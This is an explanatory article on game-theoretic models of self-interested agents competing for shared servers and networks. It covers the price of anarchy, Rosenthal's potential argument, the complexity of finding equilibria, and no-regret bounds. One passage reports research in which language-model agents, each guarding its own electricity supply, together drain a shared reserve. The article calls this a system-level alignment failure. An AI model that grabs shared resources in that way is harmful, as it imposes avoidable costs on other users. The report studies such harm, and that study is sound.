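# Game-theoretic models of self-interested agents competing for shared computing resources

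## What is being modelled when agents compete for a computer?

Game-theoretic models of shared computing describe what happens when many users or programs draw on the same limited resources, such as servers, network links or memory, and each decides for itself how to use them. The decision-maker may be a person, a few lines of code or an AI model. When one party uses more, service usually slows for the rest. The models predict how demand will divide among the resources, and how much worse that division is than the best one a central planner could arrange. They belong to game theory, which the textbook chapter *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (2012) defines as "the mathematical study of interaction among independent, self-interested agents".

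The central idea, that selfish behaviour produces waste, is older than computers. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces it at least as far back as the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. In the 1980s, network engineers began to apply the same reasoning to computers that send data over shared lines. The paper credits the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou with naming this waste the price of anarchy in 2001.

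AI agents have lately added to the demand on shared systems. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*, the code-hosting service GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to multiply its capacity by ten, and by February 2026 had decided that it needed to prepare for thirty times its scale, as AI agents spread among developers. In *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, Bishop (2026) reports an outage of more than three hours in August and describes AI coding tools as having outpaced the platform's capacity planning, though an outage can have many causes. Growing demand creates a game only if each user's best choice depends on what the other users do.

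### Two servers and a thousand jobs

Pigou's example about roads applies to servers with almost no change. A thousand users each submit one job at the same moment, and each user's software must send the job to one of two servers. Server A finishes every job in 1 second, however many it receives. Server B slows as it fills. If x jobs use it, each takes x/1000 seconds.

An agent is anyone or anything that decides how to use a resource for its own ends. In this example, each of the thousand jobs has its own agent. A resource is something limited that agents share, such as a server. The load on a resource is the total demand on it at one time, measured here by the number of jobs. A delay function gives the delay at a resource for every possible load. Server A's delay function is the constant 1, and server B's is x/1000, where x is the load.

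If k of the other 999 jobs have gone to B, a job that joins them faces a delay of (k + 1)/1000 seconds, which is at most 1. A job that goes to A faces a delay of exactly 1 second. B is therefore at least as good whatever the others do, and strictly better unless all 999 of them are already there. An agent's best response is the choice that serves it best given everyone else's choices, so B is always a best response in this game.

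All thousand jobs therefore go to B, and each takes 1 second. No job would finish sooner by switching to A, since A would also take 1 second. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

A planner who could assign the jobs would do better. With x jobs on B, the total delay in seconds is

T(x) = x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1.

The slope of this curve is 2x/1000 − 1, which is zero at x = 500. With 500 jobs on each server, those on B take half a second and those on A take a full second, so the total delay is 750 seconds and the average is 0.75 seconds. Compared with the equilibrium, half of the jobs finish in half the time and none take longer. The even split would not last if the jobs were free to move, because any job on A could cut its delay from 1 second to 0.501 seconds by switching to B.

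The table shows the incentive to move from A to B at different loads. In each row, some number of jobs are already on B and one more moves there from A.

| Jobs already on B | Total delay before the move (seconds) | Time the moving job saves | Time the jobs on B lose between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 250 | 812.5 | 0.749 | 0.250 |
| 500 | 750 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| 750 | 812.5 | 0.249 | 0.750 |
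| 999 | 999.001 | 0 | 0.999 |

The last column is the congestion externality, the delay that an agent's use imposes on others. Each job on B loses only a thousandth of a second to a newcomer, but there are many jobs. Up to 500 jobs, a newcomer saves more time than the others lose in total. Past that point, every further move loses more time than it saves, but the moves continue because the software that makes them uses only the figures in the third column.

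### How to count the waste

Comparing outcomes requires a measure of total harm, called social cost. This is usually the sum of all delays or their average, which rank outcomes identically when the number of jobs is fixed. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. A value of 1 would mean that selfish choice does not raise social cost above this minimum. For the two servers, the price of anarchy is 1,000/750, or 4/3.

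Whether the selfish outcome is optimal depends on the measure. If the planner cares only about the slowest job, it is optimal, because the slowest job takes 1 second under every possible assignment of the thousand jobs. Any job on A takes 1 second, and if no job is on A, all thousand are on B and each takes 1 second. Some load-balancing models use a similar measure, based on the busiest server, so their ratios are not comparable with ratios for total delay.

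The ratio also depends on how busy the system is. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) gives it for Pigou's network as a function of total traffic. It stays at 1 up to half the traffic of the standard example, rises to a peak of 4/3 at the full amount, then falls back towards 1. In the server version, 500 selfish jobs would all choose B, and a planner would put them there too, so the ratio is 1. With 2,000, selfish jobs fill B until each job there takes a full second, and the rest use A. The total is 2,000 seconds, compared with a best possible 1,750, so the ratio is about 1.14. With 10,000 jobs it is below 1.03.

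However, the waste is still 250 seconds at every load from 1,000 jobs upwards. It looks smaller only because the total grows. An operator who pays for each wasted second should look at the difference as well as the ratio.

### Many small agents or a few large ones

The thousand-job example is an atomic model: it has a finite number of agents, and each has a noticeable effect, even if it is only a thousandth of a second. Nonatomic models treat the agents as a continuous flow in which no single agent has any effect. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) works through Pigou's example in both forms. In the nonatomic form, x is the fraction of the flow that takes the congestible route, and the delay on that route is also x. The average delay is x² − x + 1, which reaches its minimum of 0.75 when x is one half.

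The continuous version is easier to handle mathematically. If delay functions are continuous and never fall as load rises, an equilibrium always exists and all equilibria have the same social cost, so that cost can be calculated without knowing which one will occur. In atomic models, equilibria can have different social costs. Sakos points out that the atomic game also has equilibria in which one job uses the fixed-delay server. That job's delay is 1 second, and would still be 1 second if it moved to B and brought the load there back to 1,000. The total delay in these equilibria is 999.001 seconds instead of 1,000.

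A difference of a tenth of one per cent is negligible, but it grows as the number of agents falls. With only two jobs and a delay of x/2 on B, putting both jobs on B is an equilibrium with a total delay of 2 seconds. Putting one job on each server is also an equilibrium, and its total of 1.5 seconds is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is still 4/3 because it is defined by the worst equilibrium, but the two jobs could just as well settle into the better one. In larger networks, atomic models can also have worse equilibria than nonatomic ones.

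The outcome also depends on who counts as the agent. Much of the waste in the original example arose because a thousand agents made separate decisions. If a single firm owned all thousand jobs, it would bear all the delay and would split the jobs evenly. If two firms owned 500 jobs each, and each minimised the total delay of its own jobs, each would send about 333 to B in equilibrium. The total delay would be about 778 seconds, less than 4 per cent above the minimum. Each firm accounts for the delay its jobs cause one another but ignores the delay they cause the other firm's jobs.

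### Why treat software as self-interested?

In game theory, a self-interested agent needs only to have its own description of the states of the world it likes and to act on that description, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*. A program written to finish a task quickly fits this definition well enough. The agent need not be conscious or greedy. It may even care about other agents, in which case their delays affect how it ranks outcomes.

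In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (1985), John Nagle, an engineer working on the early internet, described the player in a network as "a computer executing a preprogrammed strategy". Its programmer may have tuned that strategy to benefit that one computer, whatever the effect on the network. The switches of the time forwarded packets, the small units in which networks carry data, in order of arrival. This gave the most capacity to whichever computer sent the most packets, so each computer could gain by sending more, but when they all did, less data got through. Nagle compared this with telephones that automatically redial after a failed call. Rapid redialling helps the caller but ties up the scarce equipment that sets up calls, and some countries, including Brazil, had banned such devices.

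Modern software does much the same when a request fails. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for engineers, calls retries "selfish" because the client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries do little harm when failures are rare, but when overload caused the failure, they add to the overload and can keep it going long after the original fault has gone. They also multiply when a request passes through several layers of services. If there are five layers and each tries a failing call three times, the database at the bottom receives 3⁵, or 243, times the normal load.

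Self-interest is an assumption about a particular system, and it can be wrong. Code has no interests of its own, and programmers sometimes write it to hold back. Nagle found that some implementations of the internet's main transport protocol did so under congestion and others did not, and Amazon has built limits on retries into the software kit it gives its customers. The assumption is most plausible where many owners write or tune their own software and each hears only from its own users. But the problem can also arise under a single owner. Amazon's engineers met it among their own services, where there is "almost no way to coordinate between all of the clients".

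The agents in these models are self-interested but not malicious. Nagle set aside the case of a computer that impersonates many others to get a larger share, calling it an attack and a matter for network security. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly studies harm without malice, using four language-model agents in charge of electricity users who share a limited reserve. Each agent aims to keep its own supply running, and none is told to protect the reserve. The paper uses the term "system-level alignment failure" for cases in which individually harmless actions add up, through a shared environment, to public harm that the agents could have avoided.

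The models make some questionable assumptions. They usually reduce everything an agent wants to a single number, such as its delay, and assume that the agent minimises the expected value of that number. Jackson and colleagues stress that this is a substantive claim. A user with a deadline, for instance, may not care about delay at all until the deadline passes. Calculations like the one for the two servers also assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium, without explaining how they would find it.

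### What an agent may control

In the two-server example, agents decide only where to send a job. Agents in other models make a different decision, and families of models differ mainly in what that decision is.

| What the agent decides | How the decision can burden others | Family of models |
|---|---|---|
| Which server or link to use | Everyone already there slows down | Congestion games, including selfish routing and load balancing |
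| Whether to join a queue | Those behind wait longer | Queueing games |
| When to retry | Attempts collide, or keep an overloaded server busy | Contention games |
| How much to request | Requests together exceed what the resource can serve | Commons games |
| What need to report | An exaggerated claim takes from an honest one | Allocation rules without money |
| What to bid | A higher bid raises the price for everybody | Auctions and proportional sharing |

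A real program often controls several of these at once. It picks a server, sets the size of its request and decides how soon to try again. Most models fix all but one of these choices to keep the mathematics manageable, and a result from one family of models may not hold in another.

In a congestion game, each agent picks resources, and the benefit of using each resource depends only on how many agents picked it. The two servers are about the smallest example. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) models a closely related game in which customers divide their demand among companies that sell access to language models. The customers weigh each company's price, crowding and wait for the first piece of the answer, and each customer's choice affects the service the others get.

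Some resources have a sharper limit than server B. Their capacity is the load they can serve per unit of time, or the number of agents they can serve at once, and they are overloaded when load exceeds it. Agents may then have to decide whether to use the resource at all. In Johnson's (2026) *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, each AI agent decides in every round whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing that a capacity limit exists or how many other agents there are. This differs slightly from a queueing game, where an agent that finds a line can weigh the wait against the value of being served. In contention games, agents decide only when to use the resource. In models of a shared radio channel, for example, a sender whose message has collided with another chooses the probability of transmitting again.

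When agents choose how much computing power to request, their requests can add up to more than the server's capacity, even if each request is sensible for the agent that makes it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five AI services, for images, text, video, code and voice, that share one server and request computing power to serve their users.

Models that use reports or bids assume that someone collects them and divides the resource by a rule. If a scheduler hands out memory according to what each user says it needs, users may overstate their needs. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting. With bids, an agent that overstates its need has to pay for it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) test language-model agents on one bidding scheme, the Kelly mechanism. The price of a unit is the sum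 of all bids divided by the capacity, and each agent receives what its bid will buy. If the capacity is 100 units and two agents bid 1 and 3 dollars, a unit costs 4 cents and they receive 25 and 75 units. If the first agent raises its bid to 3 dollars, the price rises to 6 cents and the second agent's share drops to 50 units, although its own bid has not changed.

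## Do selfish agents reach a stable division of the load?

A Nash equilibrium is a useful prediction only if the agents have some way of reaching it. The obvious way is for jobs to move, one after another, to wherever they would finish sooner, until no job would gain by moving. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, this kind of adjustment never ends, because at least one player would always do better with a different choice. In congestion games it does end if the agents move one at a time, and the proof takes only a few lines.

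### Rosenthal's theorem

A congestion game consists of n agents, a set of resources, a list of options for each agent and a delay function for each resource. An option is a set of one or more resources, since a job may need both a server and the network link that leads to it. The delay function dᵣ(k) gives the delay that resource r causes each of its users when k agents use it. Each agent aims to minimize its total delay, which is the sum of the delays on all the resources in its chosen option.

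Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every such game has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which each agent makes a definite choice and does not randomise. The proof uses a single number, the potential, which depends on how all the agents have divided themselves. For each resource, add its delay at 1 user, at 2 users and so on up to its current number of users, nᵣ. Then add these sums over all resources:

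Φ = Σᵣ [dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(nᵣ)].

Suppose that one agent changes its choice while everyone else stays put. On each resource that it leaves, the sum loses its last term, dᵣ(nᵣ), which is the delay the agent had there. On each resource that it joins, the sum gains a new term, dᵣ(nᵣ + 1), which is the delay the agent will have there. Resources that it used before and still uses contribute no change. Therefore

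change in Φ = the moving agent's new cost − its old cost.

Agents move only to lower their own costs, so every move lowers Φ, and no division of the load can occur twice. There are finitely many divisions, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any order of moves, and an agent need only find a better option each time, not the best one.

In one example, three equal jobs share two servers. With k jobs on it, the first server delays each job by k seconds, while the second delays each by 2k seconds when it has k jobs.

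| Jobs on first server | Jobs on second server | Delay on first (seconds) | Delay on second (seconds) | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 |

With all three jobs on the first server, one of them can cut its delay from 3 seconds to 2 by moving to the second, and the potential falls by the same amount, from 6 to 5. The moves then end, because switching servers would raise the delay of either job on the first server from 2 seconds to 4, and that of the job on the second from 2 to 3.

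The potential does not measure welfare. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) remark in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that it has no such intuitive interpretation and "just accurately absorbs progress". In the earlier example of a thousand jobs, the even split has a potential of 625.25 and a total delay of 750 seconds. As the remaining jobs move to server B, the potential falls to 500.5 while the total delay rises to 1,000 seconds.

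In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly the amount any agent gains or loses by moving alone. Rosenthal's theorem shows that all congestion games are potential games. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, so finite games with an exact potential are the same as congestion games apart from labelling, as *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) restates. Agents also eventually stop moving if the function falls by any amount whenever an agent gains from a move, and Fabrikant and colleagues show that many more games have such a function.

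### What breaks the guarantee

Rosenthal's proof fails if agents move at the same time. When all three jobs are on the first server, any one of them would take 2 seconds if it moved alone to the empty second server. If they all move at once, each takes 6 seconds and the potential doubles to 12. They may then all move back, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Randomness can prevent this. In *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, Even-Dar and Mansour studied n identical users of m parallel links who all reconsider at once but choose randomly whether to leave an overloaded link. Under a rule that balances the expected load, the users reach an equilibrium in an expected number of rounds of order log log n + log m, which grows extremely slowly with the number of users.

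Differences in job size cause a more basic problem. In Rosenthal's sum, every agent adds one unit of load, so the last term always equals the delay of whichever agent leaves. When jobs differ in size, the terms depend on the order in which the agents are added. According to *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011), potentials exist only for linear or exponential delay functions. With other functions, there may be no pure equilibrium. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) cites games without one, some in networks with quadratic delays and others in which every agent has size 1 or 2. However, if the delay functions are polynomials of degree d, there is always a division of the load in which no agent can cut its delay by more than a factor of d by moving.

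These counterexamples depend on agents using several resources at once. If each job uses one machine, and the machine delays all its jobs equally, jobs of different sizes still reach a stable division. Fabrikant and colleagues prove a result of this type by listing the machines' delays from longest to shortest. If jobs of sizes 5, 3 and 2 start on one of two identical machines, where the delay equals the total size of the jobs present, the list is (10, 0). If the job of size 3 moves, the list becomes (7, 3). The job of size 2 can then cut its delay from 7 to 5 by moving too. The list becomes (5, 5), and no job gains by moving again. Each move takes a job off a machine with some delay D and leaves both machines involved with delays below D, so the list keeps falling in dictionary order and can never repeat. Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour found in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load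 Balancing* that the number of moves depends heavily on the job sizes.

Agents may also experience different delays on the same server, perhaps because one job needs a graphics chip and another needs fast storage. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, showed that a pure equilibrium still always exists if the agents are equal-sized and each picks one resource, but that they can keep switching in a cycle and never reach it. The table gives a version of his example with three agents and three servers. Each agent has a favourite server, where it takes 1 second alone and at least 4 seconds when sharing, and a backup, where it takes 2 seconds alone and 3 seconds with one other agent. The remaining server is far too slow for it. Agent 1's favourite is C and its backup is B, agent 2's are A and C, and agent 3's are B and A.

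| Servers used by agents 1, 2 and 3 | Next move | Mover's delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, A | Agent 1 moves to C | 2 → 1 |
| C, A, A | Agent 2 moves to C | 4 → 3 |
| C, C, A | Agent 3 moves to B | 2 → 1 |
| C, C, B | Agent 1 moves to B | 4 → 3 |
| B, C, B | Agent 2 moves to A | 2 → 1 |
| B, A, B | Agent 3 moves to A | 4 → 3 |

The last move restores the first row. Every move is a best response, yet the agents never reach the equilibrium in which each has its favourite server to itself. The cycle depends on the order of moves. If agent 2 moves first from the top row, it goes to C, which leaves all three agents alone on their backups, and none can gain by moving. Milchtaich proved that with n agents and r resources, any starting point leads to an equilibrium through some sequence of at most r·n(n + 1)/2 best responses. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, the agents will therefore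 eventually reach an equilibrium with probability one. With only two servers, cycles are impossible.

An equilibrium may not exist when agents have both unequal sizes and agent-specific delays. In Milchtaich's example, agents of sizes 1, 2 and 3 can each use two servers, labelled left and right. The agents are arranged in a ring, and each does best by choosing the opposite side from the agent before it. They cannot all do this because three is odd.

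Whether a pure equilibrium exists also depends on which combinations of resources agents can choose. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) reviews results for matroid games, in which an agent can improve its choice by swapping one resource at a time. An example is a job that may run on any three of ten servers. These games have a pure equilibrium with either unequal sizes or agent-specific delays. Neither case has this guarantee when agents choose routes through a network, where changing one link usually means changing others. With agent-specific delays, even deciding whether a two-agent network game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, according to *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games*, which means that no fast algorithm for it is known.

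### How long the moves can take

Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that the agents eventually stop moving, but it doesn't limit the number of moves. University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020), a set of lecture notes, gives an upper limit. If delays are whole numbers, each move lowers the potential by at least 1, so the number of moves is at most twice the product of the number of resources, the number of agents and the largest delay. This limit is useful when the delays are small, but a 30-digit delay is short to write down and raises the limit to an astronomical number of moves.

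An algorithm is fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems whose goal is to find a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. For each problem in PLS, fast algorithms can score any candidate solution and find an improving change if one exists. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is in PLS because the potential serves as the score and one agent's move counts as a small change. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any PLS-complete problem.

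Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for general congestion games. They start from a puzzle, already known to be PLS-complete, in which each agent picks one of two sides and belongs to several groups of three. If all members of a group pick the same side, the group incurs a penalty, which is different for each group. The task is to find an arrangement in which no single agent can lower the total penalty by switching sides. To turn the puzzle into a congestion game, they give each group one resource for each side. Each resource has no delay with up to two users and a delay equal to the group's penalty with three. An agent that picks a side uses that side's resource in all its groups, so an equilibrium of the game solves the puzzle.

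The same construction yields games with starting points from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) adds that in some games this is true of almost all starting points. If the number of moves doubled with each additional agent, 60 agents could need 2⁶⁰ moves, which would take more than 36 years at a billion moves a second.

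Even an approximate equilibrium is hard to find in general. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* shows that it is PLS-complete to find a division in which no agent can cut its cost by a chosen factor. The 2011 paper on efficient computation gives a fast algorithm that achieves some constant factor, but only under mild restrictions on the game.

When agents may randomise, a second complexity class, PPAD, becomes relevant. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may choose with fixed probabilities. PPAD contains problems whose solutions must exist for the same reason that a path with a beginning must have an end. The path may run through exponentially many points, and an algorithm can look up only the neighbours of one point at a time. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts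 the proofs that computing an equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, first for four players and soon after for two. NP-completeness does not fit this problem because an equilibrium always exists. Given that fact, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the problem as "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be".

A congestion game has both a potential and a guaranteed randomised equilibrium, which gave some hope that finding any equilibrium would be easier. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, showed that finding one is as hard as any problem in both PLS and PPAD. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, extended this to networks in which each link's delay is proportional to its number of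 users. All these results are strong evidence of difficulty, but none proves that a fast algorithm cannot exist.

### A scheduler with a few milliseconds

A scheduler that assigns each equal job to one server can still find an equilibrium quickly if delays never fall as load rises. It places the jobs one by one, each on the server that would then delay it least. This fills the places with the least delay first, which minimises the potential, so the result is an equilibrium. With 100 jobs and 10 servers, this takes about 1,000 comparisons, well within a few milliseconds. Fabrikant and colleagues give a fast method for the harder case in which each of n agents needs a route between the same two points of a network. They replace each link with n parallel links that carry one agent each and have delays d(1), d(2) and so on, then route the agents so that the delays on the new links they use have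 the smallest possible sum.

Jobs that move by themselves take longer to settle, but not exponentially long if each job uses one server. With m servers and n equal jobs, there are at most mn different delays, one for each server at each load. If we rank these delays from shortest to longest, a job moves only to a lower rank, so a potential built from ranks instead of delays falls by at least 1 with every move. The potential starts no higher than n times mn, so the jobs make at most mn² moves, or 100,000 for 100 jobs and 10 servers. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) uses a similar bound for matroid games.

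The hard cases arise when jobs need particular combinations of servers, links and memory, and even then the exponentially long sequences require delays that differ enormously in scale. A scheduler can avoid those sequences by rounding delays to whole milliseconds and capping them at one second, but the Bonn limit for 100 agents and 20 resources is still 4 million moves, which would take more than an hour at a millisecond each. The real number may be far smaller, but a scheduler with a deadline cannot assume so, and new jobs will usually have arrived before the moves end. It can make the improvements it has time for and treat the result as provisional. Anyone who models such a system has a related problem because, as Babichenko and Rubinstein argue, if a specially designed central algorithm cannot find an equilibrium, there is little reason to expect selfish agents to find one unaided.

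## How much is lost when each agent chooses its own server?

Agents may still divide the load badly even after they have all stopped switching servers. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed measuring this loss by the ratio now called the price of anarchy. The paper applied the ratio to a very simple network of parallel links, which models jobs choosing servers equally well.

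### The load on the busiest server

In the simplest version, each agent has one job, the jobs differ in size, and each agent picks one of m identical servers. The load on a server is the total size of its jobs, and each agent wants the smallest load it can get, counting its own job. Social cost is the load on the busiest server.

Suppose four jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1 share two servers. If both large jobs are on one server and both small jobs on the other, the loads are 4 and 2. A large job that moved would still face a load of 4, and a small job that moved would face a load of 5 instead of 2. No job gains by moving, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Putting one large and one small job on each server would give loads of 3 and 3, so the highest load at this equilibrium is 4/3 of the optimum.

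Two servers can do no worse than this, and a short argument gives the limit for any number. Let L be the load on the busiest server at an equilibrium. If that server has only one job, L is already the best possible, because the job has to run somewhere. If it has two or more, the smallest has size at most L/2. Since that job does not gain by moving, every other server must have a load of at least L/2. The total work is then at least L + (m − 1)L/2, or (m + 1)L/2, and even a perfect split would put (m + 1)L/(2m) on each server. The price of anarchy is therefore at most

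2m/(m + 1) = 2 − 2/(m + 1).

For ten servers the bound is about 1.82, and it stays below 2 for any number of servers. Some sets of jobs reach the bound exactly. One example has two jobs of size 1 on one server and m jobs of size 1/m on each of the others, where m is the number of servers.

If agents randomise, the worst ratio grows without limit as the number of servers increases. Suppose m jobs of size 1 each pick one of m servers at random. No job can lower its expected load by choosing differently, so this too is an equilibrium, while a planner would give each job its own server, for a maximum load of 1. With two jobs and two servers, the jobs collide half the time and the expected load on the busier server is 1.5. With 100 of each, the busiest server has about 4 jobs on average, and with a million of each, about 9. The worst ratio grows slowly, in proportion to log m / log log m.

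### Total delay with many small agents

Most later work adds up the delays of all agents instead. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that, for nonatomic traffic in networks of any shape, the total delay at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum if each resource's delay has the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative. The earlier example of two servers and a thousand jobs reaches 4/3, so the bound cannot be lower.

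Their proof starts with the same traffic at half the volume. Let C be the total delay at equilibrium. An extra unit of traffic on a resource with load x adds 2ax + b to the total, which is its own delay of ax + b plus the ax it imposes on the others. At half the load, an extra unit adds ax + b, which is the delay at the full equilibrium load. Selfish traffic uses only the routes where that delay is smallest, so halving the equilibrium flow gives the best routing of half the traffic. The total delay of this routing is at least C/4. Each unit in the other half then adds at least the equilibrium delay on its route, so this half adds at least C/2. Any routing of the full traffic therefore has a total delay of at least 3C/4.

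The limit depends on how steeply delay rises with load, not on the network's size or complexity. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that for nonatomic traffic two parallel links are enough to produce the worst ratio, if one of them may have a constant delay.

### Total delay with a few large agents

Atomic agents can lose more. In one example, three agents each have their own server and network link. Each of these six resources delays each of its users by one second for every agent using it. An agent can use either its own server and link, or the other two agents' servers and the next agent's link, where agent 1 follows agent 3.

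If all three agents use their own resources, each takes 2 seconds. If all three choose the alternative, every server has two users and every link has one, so each agent takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds. An agent that switched back alone would be the third user of its server and the second user of its link, so it would still take 3 + 2 = 5 seconds. Since an agent gains nothing by switching, this outcome is an equilibrium. Its total delay is 15 seconds instead of 6, a ratio of 5/2. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias, who devised this kind of example in 2005, also proved that no atomic game with equal-sized agents and straight-line delays has a higher ratio.

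The proof fits a general pattern called smoothness. Let s be what the agents actually do and s* the outcome with the lowest total delay. Write C for total delay, and cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the delay of agent i if it alone switches to its part in s*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

Consider a resource with delay ak + b for k users, and let x agents use it in s and y in s*. An agent that switches to it alone finds at most x + 1 users there, including itself. The resource therefore contributes at most y[a(x + 1) + b] to the left side. For whole numbers x and y that are not negative,

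y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

The tightest case is y = 1, where the right side exceeds the left by (x − 1)(x − 2)/3, which is never negative for a whole number x. Multiplying by a, adding the terms in b and summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. At a Nash equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the left side of the smoothness condition. This gives C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s), so C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*). By the same steps, any (λ, μ)-smooth game with μ below 1 has a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ).

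### Agents that never settle

Agents sometimes take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium, so a bound that held only at equilibrium would be of little use. The smoothness bound can also apply outside equilibrium, because its proof uses equilibrium only once, to show that no agent would have done better by switching to one particular fixed option. Agents can satisfy that condition on average without ever settling.

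An agent's regret over T rounds is its total delay minus the total delay of the best single option, chosen in hindsight. Under no-regret learning, regret per round shrinks towards zero. One such method, multiplicative weights, gives each option a weight, cuts the weight after each round according to the delay that the option would have had, and picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. With suitable step sizes, regret grows no faster than the square root of T, whatever the other agents do. If R is the sum of all the agents' regrets, averaging the smoothness argument over the rounds gives

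average total delay ≤ (5/2)·C(s*) + (3/2)·R/T.

The last term goes to zero as T grows, so the bound of 5/2 holds even if the agents never stop changing their choices. In the long run, the distribution of outcomes is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to one option.

Having no regret is a weak standard of good play. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs congestion games with straight-line delays and specially chosen no-regret algorithms in which every agent, in every round, picks an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other agents do.

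The same paper shows how much the total delay depends on the agents' step size. Suppose two identical servers each have delay xᵖ, where x is the share of the traffic the server receives. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if agents use multiplicative weights with a large fixed step, they overreact, and most of the traffic jumps back and forth between the servers. As the step grows, the average total delay approaches 2ᵖ times the minimum, or 16 times when p is 4. The smoothness bound does not apply because these agents have regret. An agent could have lowered its average delay by staying on one server, which would have been nearly empty every other round.

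### Steeper delays and nearly full servers

The constants 4/3 and 5/2 apply only to straight-line delays. The table gives the worst ratios when delay is a polynomial in load with no negative coefficients. The nonatomic values come from Roughgarden's earlier work and his 2007 survey, *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*. Sebastian Aland and others worked out the atomic values for agents of equal size in 2011.

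| Highest power of load in the delay | Nonatomic agents | Atomic agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 267.6 |

Selfish choice is inefficient when delays rise steeply with load, because moving a few agents off a busy server would help the rest so much. Suppose one server always takes 1 second and the other takes x¹⁰ seconds, where x is its share of the traffic. Selfish agents all choose the other server, and each waits 1 second. A planner would send 21 per cent of them to the first server, and the average delay would fall to 0.28 seconds.

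Delay on real servers can rise even more steeply when they are nearly full. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals and service times, a server that can finish u jobs a second and receives x has an average delay of 1/(u − x) seconds. With a capacity of 100 jobs a second, the delay is 0.02 seconds at 50 jobs a second, 0.1 at 90 and 1 at 99. No finite bound on the loss covers all systems with such delays, because near capacity the delay curve behaves like a polynomial of unlimited degree.

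If every server has at least a fraction β of its capacity unused at equilibrium, the ratio is again bounded, by (1 + √(1/β))/2. This bound is about 1.2 when half the capacity is unused, 2.1 when a tenth is, and 5.5 when a hundredth is. Roughgarden (2016), in *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, treats such bounds as a rigorous justification for the common practice of building networks with more capacity than they need.

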